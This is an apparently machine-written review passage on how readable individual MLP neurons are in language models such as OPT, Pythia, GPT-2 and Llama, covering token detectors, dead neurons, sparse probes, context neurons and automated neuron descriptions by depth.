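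The tokens that have no detector are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. The first half of the 66B model has about 23 neurons for every token in the vocabulary, and some of its layers have more than 25,000 neurons that are never active. If the number of neurons were the only constraint, nearly every token could have its own neuron. Yet the detectors cover only about a fifth of the vocabulary, and at most 3% of it in any one layer. The test would miss some tokens that rarely occur in 5 million tokens of text, but probably too few to explain this gap. Voita and colleagues claim only that a model *can* reserve neurons for some shallow features. On that weaker reading, a model must have enough neurons to form detectors, but something else, such as how useful a detector would be, determines which features get one.

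The study also doesn't show that dedicated neurons are more common in early layers than in late ones, because Voita and colleagues looked for detectors only in the first half of each network. A test based on counting tokens would also miss many of the neurons that the interference account predicts. For example, a neuron that is active throughout French text responds to thousands of different tokens, so it looks unselective by this measure. Voita and colleagues accept that later layers can have a few specialised neurons, and cite neurons for facts in BERT, an earlier language model from Google.

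### Bigrams and trigrams

The two accounts disagree most clearly about n-grams, and the counts seem at first to favour enumeration. In larger models, fewer distinct bigrams and trigrams (sequences of two and three tokens) accounted for a neuron's activations. Voita and colleagues also counted trigram detectors using the same three steps, but allowed up to 50 trigrams to account for a neuron's activations. Larger models had more of these detectors, each layer mostly covered new trigrams, and the number of trigrams covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

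But a neuron that responds to 50 unrelated phrases would pass this test, which is the kind of neuron the interference account predicts. A neuron that detects a single uncommon token would also pass if at most 50 different trigrams in the data ended with that token.

A rarely active neuron can also be counted as a trigram detector by chance, because the steps as described set no minimum number of activations. For example, a neuron might be active 40 times in 5 million tokens, each time on a trigram that occurs only once. Those 40 trigrams account for all its activations, and it is active on 100% of their occurrences, so it counts as a trigram detector whatever it responds to. Since live neurons are active less often in larger models, this could account for part of the growth in trigram detectors with model size. The trigram counts therefore provide little evidence about whether trigrams have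 dedicated neurons or shared ones like those Gurnee and colleagues found with probes.

### Positional neurons

Some neurons respond mainly to a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between whether a neuron is active and the token's position, which is how much you learn about one by knowing the other. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons were each active over their own set of position ranges. Together they covered all 2,048 positions, and none was redundant.

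Positions are among the easiest features to enumerate. Neurons that switch on and off repeatedly as the position increases were common in models below 6.7 billion parameters but absent from larger ones, whose positional neurons had less precise patterns. If models reserved neurons for enumerable features whenever they had room, the larger models should have had at least as many of the oscillating neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely less on absolute position, which again makes usefulness look more important than room.

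### The 350M exception

Unlike the other OPT models, the one with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons, and its neurons were not selective for a few tokens or n-grams. It did have positional neurons.

Voita and colleagues point to LayerNorm, the operation that rescales the residual stream, to explain why the 350M model differs. In that model, LayerNorm comes after each attention or MLP part, whereas in the other models each part reads a rescaled copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. The ratio of concepts to neurons can't explain the difference, because the 350M model uses the same tokeniser and corpus as the rest, and its residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, between the 768 of the 125M model and the 2,048 of the 1.3B model, which both showed the usual pattern.

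This result comes from a single model, and confirming the cause would require comparing two models that differ only in where LayerNorm is placed. Still, it is strong evidence that the number of possible features relative to neurons doesn't by itself determine how sparse the early layers are. The choice of activation function can also change how many neurons are readable.

### Why neurons die

Dead neurons could be spare capacity, an accident of training, or detectors for features so rare that none appeared in 20 million tokens.

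Voita and colleagues considered the first two possibilities and argued that the difference doesn't affect their conclusion, since neurons for extremely rare patterns would be further evidence of dedication. The rare-feature explanation is possible. If a neuron is never active in 20 million independent samples, its activation rate could still be as high as about one in 6.7 million (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate it would be active about 27,000 times in OPT's training corpus, which could be enough to learn something. Tokens in running text aren't independent, so the actual limit is higher. But we can't tell what a neuron responds to if nobody has seen it active, and if it died by accident, it isn't evidence for dedicated features.

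There is some evidence that early layers have spare capacity. Bansal and colleagues removed the MLP layers of OPT-66B one at a time and tested the model on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning. With zero or one worked example in the prompt, removing any single layer among the first 30 left accuracy about the same or better on the great majority of tasks. With five examples, some early layers did matter. The result provides little evidence about dead neurons in particular, because these tasks are unlikely to reveal the loss of a neuron for a rare word, and removing a layer also removes its live neurons.

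ReLU neurons can easily die by accident. When a neuron is below its threshold, small changes to its incoming weights leave its output at zero, so the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is also zero. If training pushes a neuron below its threshold for every input, it usually stays there unless changes elsewhere in the network reactivate it.

In more recent models, this happens early in training. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated models with ReLU on the gate and a small penalty on the size of activations. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, over 30% of neurons were dead, meaning they were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Most died within the first 1,000 or so of 30,000 steps, too early to be specialists in very rare features. When the researchers kept partly resetting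 the weights of dead neurons, almost none stayed dead, but the model's average accuracy rose only from 46.2% to 46.6%, and its prediction loss was practically unchanged. The penalty encourages inactivity, which OPT's training didn't do directly, but the first few layers were again the least active in a version trained without the penalty.

The optimizer can also cause neurons to die. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found in *Aurora* that Muon, a newer alternative to the Adam family of optimizers, can keep making only small updates to a neuron that receives a weak training signal, so the neuron never recovers. They looked for dead neurons in Rnj-1, an open 8.3-billion-parameter model whose gated neurons rarely output exactly zero. They counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of its layer's median and its weights were receiving almost no update. About 5,630 of the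 524,288 neurons met both conditions. Most were in the early layers, and beyond layer ten fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in any layer were dead.

Rnj-1 therefore has the same pattern by depth as OPT, but far fewer dead neurons, about 1% overall. Nearly all of these neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, which is evidence against their specialising in one kind of text. In another Muon-trained model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the first layer's 8,192 neurons were dead. When Dewulf and colleagues trained their own models with a version of Muon that evened out the updates across neurons, the dead neurons disappeared and the models predicted text better.

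OPT was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so Muon can't have caused its dead neurons. The Muon mechanism also doesn't explain by itself why early layers have the most dead neurons. But these results do show that many neurons in the early layers can die even when there is no shortage of features to represent. The dead neurons in OPT are probably a mixture of accident and spare capacity, and they are weak evidence for the enumeration hypothesis either way. They also pose a problem for any account in which features share neurons because neurons are scarce, since OPT leaves the most neurons unused at the same depth where Gurnee and colleagues found the most sharing in Pythia.

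### Counting when "off" isn't zero

Most current models use smooth activation functions, so the OPT method doesn't directly apply to them. Cetin and colleagues trained versions of their 1.5B model that differed only in activation function. With ReLU and no penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on each token. With SiLU, the smooth function that earlier sections called Swish, all 5,632 were non-zero, so by the OPT definition every token activates every neuron and no neurons are dead.

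One remedy is to treat small values as off, though the count then depends on the threshold we choose. Using a threshold is reasonable for at least some models, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that the activations of individual neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B have a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. We also have to decide how to count negative values, because large positive and large negative values were equally common in the neuron that the study examined most closely. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* similarly notes that the definitions of several other types of neuron need a threshold or some other change before they apply to gated models.

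*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) applied the OPT categories to subspaces of activations, which can combine many neurons. It covered GPT-2 as well as Mamba models, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The share of dead subspaces fell with depth, as the share of dead neurons did in OPT. The pattern for token detectors was less consistent, with GPT-2 covering most of its tokens in the first layer and adding few afterwards, while the larger Mamba models accumulated detectors mainly in their middle layers. Since a subspace can be selective when none of its neurons is, these counts don't measure how common dedicated neurons are.

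Counting a neuron as off whenever its incoming value is negative, as one would with ReLU, would miss activity that matters for grammar. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In each layer, they took the 1% of neurons whose incoming values, before the nonlinear function, had the most irregular distributions, and set only the negative values to zero. The models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When the researchers did the same to enough other neurons to cause equal damage to prediction overall, performance on grammar fell far less. In Llama, the model they tested layer by layer, the effect was strongest in the early layers.

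## Testing neurons with sparse probes

Voita and colleagues started from neurons and recorded which tokens activated them. Gurnee and colleagues instead chose a feature, such as French text, and searched each layer for the few neurons that best predict it. Their 2023 study covers seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order, so they differ mainly in size.

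The team tested over 100 features in ten collections: natural languages, programming languages, document sources, parts of speech, grammatical roles, word forms such as tense, plain-text properties such as capital letters, compound words, parts of LaTeX files, and facts about people.

### How a probe finds neurons

To train a sparse probe, researchers choose up to $k$ neurons from one layer and fit a logistic regression to their activations. They can rarely try every set of neurons, since a layer of 8,192 neurons has about 92 billion sets of three. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the feature, and take the top $k$.

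Gurnee and colleagues compared this shortcut with slower methods, including an algorithm that can prove its choice is the best one, and found little difference. With one neuron, the shortcut scored 0.832 on average and the algorithm 0.831. With eight neurons, they scored 0.890 and 0.902. Picking neurons at random scored 0.573 with one neuron and 0.755 with eight, so a middling score is not evidence that a neuron represents the feature.

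These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of the probe's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Suppose 100 passages in a test set are French. If the probe labels 120 passages as French and is right about 90 of them, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score is 0.82.

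The score also depends on what the probe has to tell apart. If researchers compare politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to any name will score well, even though it isn't specific to politicians. The same is true of a neuron that responds to any political content if they compare politicians' names only with other people's names.

### Neurons for "social security"

The team chose 21 compound words from the thousand most common two-word sequences in a test sample of Pythia's training corpus. Each compound, such as "social security" or "prime factors", means something different from its parts. For each one, they collected 2,000 short passages that end with the phrase, 4,000 that end with its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that end with its second word preceded by something else. The probe's input was the activations at the last token.

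Many single neurons separated the phrase from the alternatives almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the 70M model responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". In a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have mistaken it for a detector of one German word stem.

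The probe data did not reveal this because every negative example contained half of the phrase. Suppose "social security" ends at one token in 100,000, and a neuron that always responds to it also activates on one in 1,000 other tokens. The neuron could score perfectly on the probe data, yet only about 1% of its activations in ordinary text would be due to the phrase.

A later layer can still recover the phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases mostly differ from neuron to neuron. When the researchers added the three activations, the total was higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else they observed. For example, if "social security" activates each neuron at strength 1, and every other phrase activates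 at most one of them at strength 2, then "social security" totals 3 and the others total at most 2, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

A code like this can represent many phrases. Suppose each phrase uses three neurons and no two phrases share more than one. Each phrase then uses up three pairs of neurons. A layer of 8,192 neurons has about 33.6 million pairs, so the code can represent at most about 11 million phrases, with each neuron responding to about 4,000 of them. This limit applies only to the code, and computing that many phrases may need more weights than the layer has.

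The team showed similar sums for all 21 compound words in the second, third and fourth layers of Pythia 1B. They skipped the first layer because Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives only the current token and cannot detect phrases.

### Is it superposition?

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition if features don't align with individual neurons. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in early layers of Pythia 1B with random directions, each a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. If features had no tendency to align with neurons, the best random directions should have predicted the compound words about as well as the best neurons, but the neurons did better. For each compound word, usually one to five neurons stood out, and many others still scored fairly well.

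This control shows that the neurons are meaningful units, but it doesn't show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. To support that claim, the team argued that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably recognises more people than that by name, and that names are only one kind of phrase. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. Shi and colleagues define superposition more strictly, as overlapping feature directions from which a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Three-neuron sums for 21 phrases fall well short of that definition.

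*Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes a layer of 8,192 neurons from a language model that lets only its most active neurons pass on their values, and trains an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to give the same outputs for the same inputs. The small layer did this with a normalised squared error of 0.078. If the original neurons mostly did different things, each neuron in the small layer must do several of them. This shows that features can share neurons, but not that ordinary training makes them do so, because the small layer was trained only to copy the larger one.

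Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, which the circle code suggests are a sign of superposition. They multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias. The product was far more negative in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest, which is consistent with heavier superposition there.

But a neuron dedicated to one phrase would also need a negative bias. Suppose $x$ and $y$ each represent one word of a two-word phrase, with a value of 1 when that word is present and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which has a bias of $-1$, is active only when both words are present. So the weights suggest that early neurons respond to particular combinations of inputs, but the weights are weaker evidence about how many combinations each neuron responds to.

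### Neurons for French, Go and patents

The clearest candidates for dedicated neurons were context neurons, which are active on most tokens of one kind of text. The team probed for nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of documents, using each neuron's average activation over a whole passage. A neuron that responds only to French nouns could also pass that test, so they recorded the best neurons' activations on every token. They found different neurons that were active almost only in French text, Go code or US Patent Office documents. Most such neurons were in the middle layers.

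These neurons may help the model tell apart different uses of the same token. The word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but a neuron in the seventh of Pythia 1B's 16 layers responded to it only in Go. Some of the exceptions make sense. The French neuron also responded to French names in non-French text, and many code neurons were inactive in comments, which are often in plain English.

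To see whether the models used these neurons, the researchers set them to zero one at a time. Each time, predictions became worse on the kind of text that neuron responded to and hardly changed on other text. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% in the 70M model and 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect of removing one was 40 times smaller. Its French neuron may be just as selective, but the model evidently has other ways to predict French text. It is therefore less clear that this neuron is dedicated, meaning that it carries most of what its layer represents about French. The team also found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but removing single neurons had very little effect on the model's answers about these facts.

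### What changes in larger models

Larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature on average, but the trend depended on the feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as models grew. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models had the most predictive single neurons.

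Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. A small model learns only the features that reduce its loss most, while a larger one can also represent rarer features, so neurons for them appear. But a larger model can also split one feature over several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, whereas a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalized for emphasis online. Each of these neurons would be easier to interpret than the original, but the best single-neuron score for "all capitals" would fall.

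This complicates measuring how readable a network's neurons are by probing for a fixed list of features. It also complicates the idea that extra neurons go to features that shared neurons in smaller models. The compound words had about the same score in models with 12,288 neurons as in models with 524,288, so adding neurons was not enough by itself to give these words their own neurons.

### What a high score can hide

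If one neuron predicts a feature poorly and several predict it well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a union of narrower features. For example, a network could have separate neurons for baseball, basketball and football players. Together, the three would predict "athlete", although each has one meaning. Researchers can check for this by testing whether only one of the neurons is active at a time. A combination of features is harder to distinguish from superposition. "Living female footballer" might need a neuron for each of three properties, and all three would be active at once, as they would be in superposition.

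A neuron with a high score can also respond to something other than what its label describes. The neurons for types of athlete each responded to a sport in general, except the one for ice hockey, which seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

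The same weakness applies to the context neurons. If the French neuron also responds to something that occurs once in a million tokens, a random sample probably won't reveal it. All the French passages in the probe data came from proceedings of the European Parliament. Recording activations on other text helps, but Gurnee and colleagues accept that they can't prove any neuron is monosemantic. Their models all come from one family and share a training corpus, and the features they tested were all yes-or-no or categorical.

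Some features had no small set of neurons that represented them. Sparse probes did poorly on prefixes and suffixes, and a search for a neuron for false statements also failed.

### Looking up facts about athletes

Names of people are phrases too, and a model has to combine a first name and a surname to identify the person. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They found that the first two attention layers combine the parts of the name, and the third to seventh of the 32 MLP layers then convert the name into a representation of the sport. A simplified version of the model with only these five MLP layers was still right 86% of the time. But the team could not trace this conversion to particular neurons or even to a single layer.

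A layer can't identify an athlete's sport by adding up separate evidence from the first and last names, because the model has to link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without linking a Michael Duncan to it. Google DeepMind tested the simplest explanation, a version of the "social security" code, in three ways, and it failed each time. Under this explanation, each neuron would detect several full names, each name would activate many neurons, and those neurons together would identify the right sport.

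Two results count against the explanation. It implies that the five layers work in parallel, but blocking the connections between them made the model's answers worse. It also implies that the same neurons supply every fact about a person, but when the team removed neurons one at a time while testing nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another.

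The last test measured how far each neuron responds to a full name beyond what the first name and surname contribute separately:

$$E = \bar a_{11} - \bar a_{10} - \bar a_{01} + \bar a_{00}.$$

Here $\bar a_{11}$ is the average activation for "Michael Jordan", $\bar a_{10}$ for other people called Michael, $\bar a_{01}$ for other people called Jordan, and $\bar a_{00}$ for everyone else. A neuron that is active only for the full name has $E = 1$, one that adds the two parts has $E = 0$, and one that responds to either part has $E = -1$. The neurons that passed the sport on to later layers should have combined the two parts themselves. In the median case, only about 23% of the effect came from neurons that did this, and the rest came from neurons that received a signal earlier neurons had already combined.

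The team did find one meaningful neuron, in the sixth layer, which was more active for baseball players. When they fixed it at its average value, the loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so it was important but not monosemantic.

These results are evidence against the idea that early layers reserve a neuron for each athlete. They also show that the simple sums found for compound words don't extend to every kind of phrase. They don't establish superposition, because many different complicated mechanisms could explain the failure to find a simple one. Nanda later described the results as "fairly negative" and said the field should pursue other approaches. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) avoids reverse-engineering by giving a formula for building MLP layers that store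 a chosen set of facts, so researchers already know exactly how the facts are stored.

Later steps in a computation may be easier to find in neurons. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing these neurons' activations.

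### Later work on context neurons

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) tracked a neuron in Pythia 70M that responds to German text. By the end of training, it separated German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. Fixing it at its average value for English text raised the loss on German by over 10%, which confirms that a model can depend heavily on one context neuron.

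During training, 229 neurons reached a score of at least 0.85 at some point, but most had no noticeable effect on predictions when removed. Many scored well only briefly, early on. The test also used only German and English, so a neuron that responded to all languages other than English would have scored well. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is dedicated to one feature.

The timing is also hard to explain under the interference account, in which a feature gets its own neuron because errors in it would raise the loss substantially. The German neuron had a score of 0.9 by the 13th saved copy of the model, yet removing it at the 20th raised the loss by only 0.4%. The model came to depend on the neuron long after the neuron had become accurate.

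The model depended on the German neuron partly because later layers used it to predict how common German phrases continue. Removing the neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 three-token sequences, which the researchers had selected because the neuron mattered for them. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the neuron reduces interference by preventing shared phrase detectors from responding to unrelated text. This would explain why a model has both single-feature neurons and shared ones, but it is speculative. The model had already learned to predict these phrases without the German neuron, and its predictions did not clearly improve when it began using the neuron for them.

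Context neurons also occur much earlier than the middle layers. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six attention heads in that layer spread their attention over a long stretch of text, and together they act roughly like a weighted average of the preceding tokens. Their combined contribution to neuron $j$'s incoming value is approximately

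$$\sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ depends on how far back token $x_i$ is, and $c_j(x_i)$ is how strongly that token pushes neuron $j$ up or down. Gibson could calculate every $c_j$ from the weights after running the model on a single ordinary text. For one neuron, the tokens with the largest positive values included "favour", "BBC" and "Melbourne", and those with the largest negative values included "favor", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

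The approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution. But Gibson kept the current token fixed as "the", so the result shows that the surrounding text influences these neurons but doesn't rule out other influences. A second neuron in the same layer also responded to British English, so neither neuron is obviously dedicated to it.

Architecture explains part of the difference in depth. GPT-2's first MLP layer reads the output of the attention heads in its own block, which Pythia's first MLP layer can't do. After the first layer, even Pythia's early layers use some distant context. When Nanda and colleagues cut the text down to the last few tokens, the early residual stream changed slightly, with the largest changes at punctuation and common words such as "of". Context neurons therefore aren't confined to the middle layers, although the ones Gurnee and colleagues tested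 may be more selective than those in GPT-2's first layer.

Many newer models use a mixture of experts, which replaces one MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used probes to test 12 models on 58 concepts, mostly of the kinds that Gurnee and colleagues used. Single neurons predicted the concepts better in experts than in ordinary MLP layers. The advantage was larger in models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts.

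The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the researchers tested each expert only on the tokens it received and then reported the best result over all experts and layers, which gave more chances of a high score. The finding also fits both accounts. An expert that receives only some kinds of text has fewer features to represent, and features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other. The researchers report only the best layer for each concept, so their results don't show how readable neurons vary with depth.

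### Comparing the OPT and Pythia studies

The two 2023 studies seem to disagree about early layers, but they looked for different things.

| | Voita and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, 125M to 66B | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B |
| Activation function | ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero | GeLU, with no sharp line between active and inactive |
| Features | Whatever tokens, n-grams or positions activate a neuron | Over 100 features chosen in advance |
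| Layers searched for detectors | First half | All |
| Criterion | A few tokens account for at least 95% of activations | A few neurons predict the feature, followed by closer inspection |

The OPT test would miss context neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues never probed for single words. Also, only OPT models with at least 13 billion parameters had many token detectors from the first layer, and the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied is about half that size.

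The enumeration hypothesis is consistent with both OPT's token detectors and Pythia's polysemantic phrase neurons. A large model could have enough early neurons to reserve some for tokens, but phrases are far more numerous and would have to share neurons. OPT's trigram detectors don't contradict this, because they could be shared neurons too.

However, Gurnee and colleagues took their phrases from the thousand most common word pairs, and a single layer of Pythia 1B has about eight times that many neurons. If models reserved early neurons for the most useful n-grams, "social security" should have been a good candidate. The probe searches for the best available neuron, so it would probably have found a dedicated one in the layers that the team examined. The interference account explains the sharing better because, under that account, mutually exclusive phrases can share neurons however common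 they are.

The context neurons in Pythia's middle layers also support the interference account, under which the kind of feature matters more than the layer. The enumeration hypothesis predicts these neurons only if we count languages as a separate small set. The German phrases fit the interference account too. Quirke and colleagues note that the phrases aren't aligned with individual neurons, although their detectors are in the last third of the network, well past the layers where Gurnee and colleagues found the most sharing.

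The interference account explains OPT's token detectors less well, because tokens are mutually exclusive, as phrases are, and should share neurons just as easily. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that prefixes and suffixes lack their own neurons because the token's starting vector already contains this information. But that vector also identifies the token itself, so their suggestion doesn't explain why tokens have their own neurons.

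Interference between features in a neuron's output might explain the detectors. Most detectors push the residual stream away from the token that activated them. If one neuron did this for both "weather" and "school", it would also subtract "school" from the stream whenever the word was "weather". Two features that never occur together could therefore still interfere if they shared a neuron. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for why about four-fifths of OPT's vocabulary has no detector.

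## Rating neurons at different depths and changing the architecture

The OPT and Pythia studies each looked for particular kinds of neuron. Researchers can also have one language model describe every neuron in a second model, then score each description by how well it predicts the neuron's activity. Because every neuron gets a score, they can compare whole layers.

### How a neuron gets a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed this method at OpenAI with GPT-4, the company's strongest model at the time. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps:

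1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record a neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some new text.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the score.

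A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and a score of 0 means they are useless. A neuron with several meanings scores below 1 even if the description captures one of them perfectly. Suppose a neuron is active equally often and equally strongly for $n$ rare, unrelated features, and the description covers exactly one. The correlation is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred.

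Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also calculated scores on a mixture of random text and text that strongly activates the neuron.

Correlation doesn't test whether the description captures the parts of the neuron's activity that affect the model's output. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a stricter test that the OpenAI team used as a standard. The team replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much the model's output changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation, which contains no information about the text. If the first change is a quarter the size of the second, the score is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation,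 which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Scores that fall with depth, and scores that don't

Most descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons were poor. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons weren't very interesting. Scores fell with depth, and Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Scores were also lower for larger models, and OpenAI suggested that this was "possibly because later layers are harder to explain".

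These results resemble the OPT counts, in which a very small share of early neurons responded to a word or two. They seem to support the view that dedicated neurons are most common in early layers, but the pattern did not hold in a newer model.

In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an explainer model write 25 descriptions for each neuron and kept the best. Llama's neurons are gated, so the team described positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's activation was most positive in text about the eastern Sierra or the East Coast and most negative in text about the Pacific Northwest. The project cost about $21,000.

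The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through the network, and then rose again. Two other explainer models gave a similar curve. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, so few neurons there scored near the average. A layer that mixed dedicated neurons with heavily shared ones would produce this pattern, but Choi and colleagues don't report what distinguishes the two clusters.

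The scores are much higher than OpenAI's, but we can't compare them directly. On 100 random neurons, the best descriptions averaged 0.61, whereas OpenAI's average for GPT-2 XL was 0.151. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator for the task. When they used an untrained simulator with OpenAI's prompt, the same descriptions averaged 0.38. The remaining difference could come from the subject model, the text or the 25 attempts. A human expert who described the same 100 neurons scored 0.55 with the trained simulator and 0.34 with the untrained one, so by 2024 automated descriptions scored higher than at least one expert's. In 2023, OpenAI had found GPT-4's descriptions worse than people's.

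A single description cannot capture a neuron with several meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore split each description into separate conditions, grouped similar conditions together, and had GPT-4o rewrite each group's description up to five times to improve its score. They did this at four depths in three models. The table gives the average score, with the average number of groups per neuron in brackets.

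| Model | Layer 5 | Layer 9 or 10 | Layer 18 or 20 | Deepest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 (5.1) | 0.39 (5.5) | 0.52 (4.7) | 0.41 (4.5) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 (2.5) | 0.62 (2.5) | 0.62 (2.2) | 0.55 (2.3) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.59 (2.3) | 0.57 (2.4) | 0.56 (2.3) | 0.57 (2.4) |

Llama's score is again lowest around a third of the way through the model, where its neurons also have the most groups. Gemma's scores mostly fall with depth. Qwen's hardly change, although the deepest layer tested is only about 70% of the way through that model.

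These figures cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which excludes any neuron that responds to one rare phrase. The number of groups is also a poor measure of how many unrelated meanings a neuron has. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used an approach based on Transluce's to describe some of the neurons. It described one neuron in Llama's layer 5 as responding to the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* gives the same neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. These look like broader and narrower versions of one idea, so the neuron may well be monosemantic.

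### What a low score means

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the neuron is polysemantic. A poor description also produces a low score, however few meanings the neuron has, and descriptions are often poor. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, neurons scored 0.147 on average. By the formula above, a neuron with a perfect description of one of its meanings would need about 46 equally strong meanings to score that low. Neurons like the phrase detectors in Pythia's early layers could have that many.

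A neuron's score can depend heavily on which description is tested. One neuron in Llama's last layer responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Of the five descriptions the explainer proposed, the one that listed these fragments scored 0.86. The others, which mentioned technical terms, official documents, reliability and capital letters, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. If the explainer had proposed only one description, this neuron would probably have looked unreadable. Lee and colleagues found that the layout of the explainer's prompt can also affect the score. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, showing the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the layout made almost no difference.

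OpenAI tested whether layer 10 contained anything easier to describe than its neurons. The team started from random directions, each a weighted combination of neurons, and alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, so the explainer's limits can't be the only reason that layer's neurons scored poorly. Layer 10 contains readable information that isn't aligned with neurons, but the model may not use these particular directions, because the procedure selected them for being easy to describe.

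Some neurons may have one meaning that is hard to put into words. If concepts become subtler with depth, scores would fall even if the share of monosemantic neurons stayed the same. This may explain the drop in scores that OpenAI saw in GPT-2 XL, but it can't fully explain the scores in Llama, where the average rises after layer 11.

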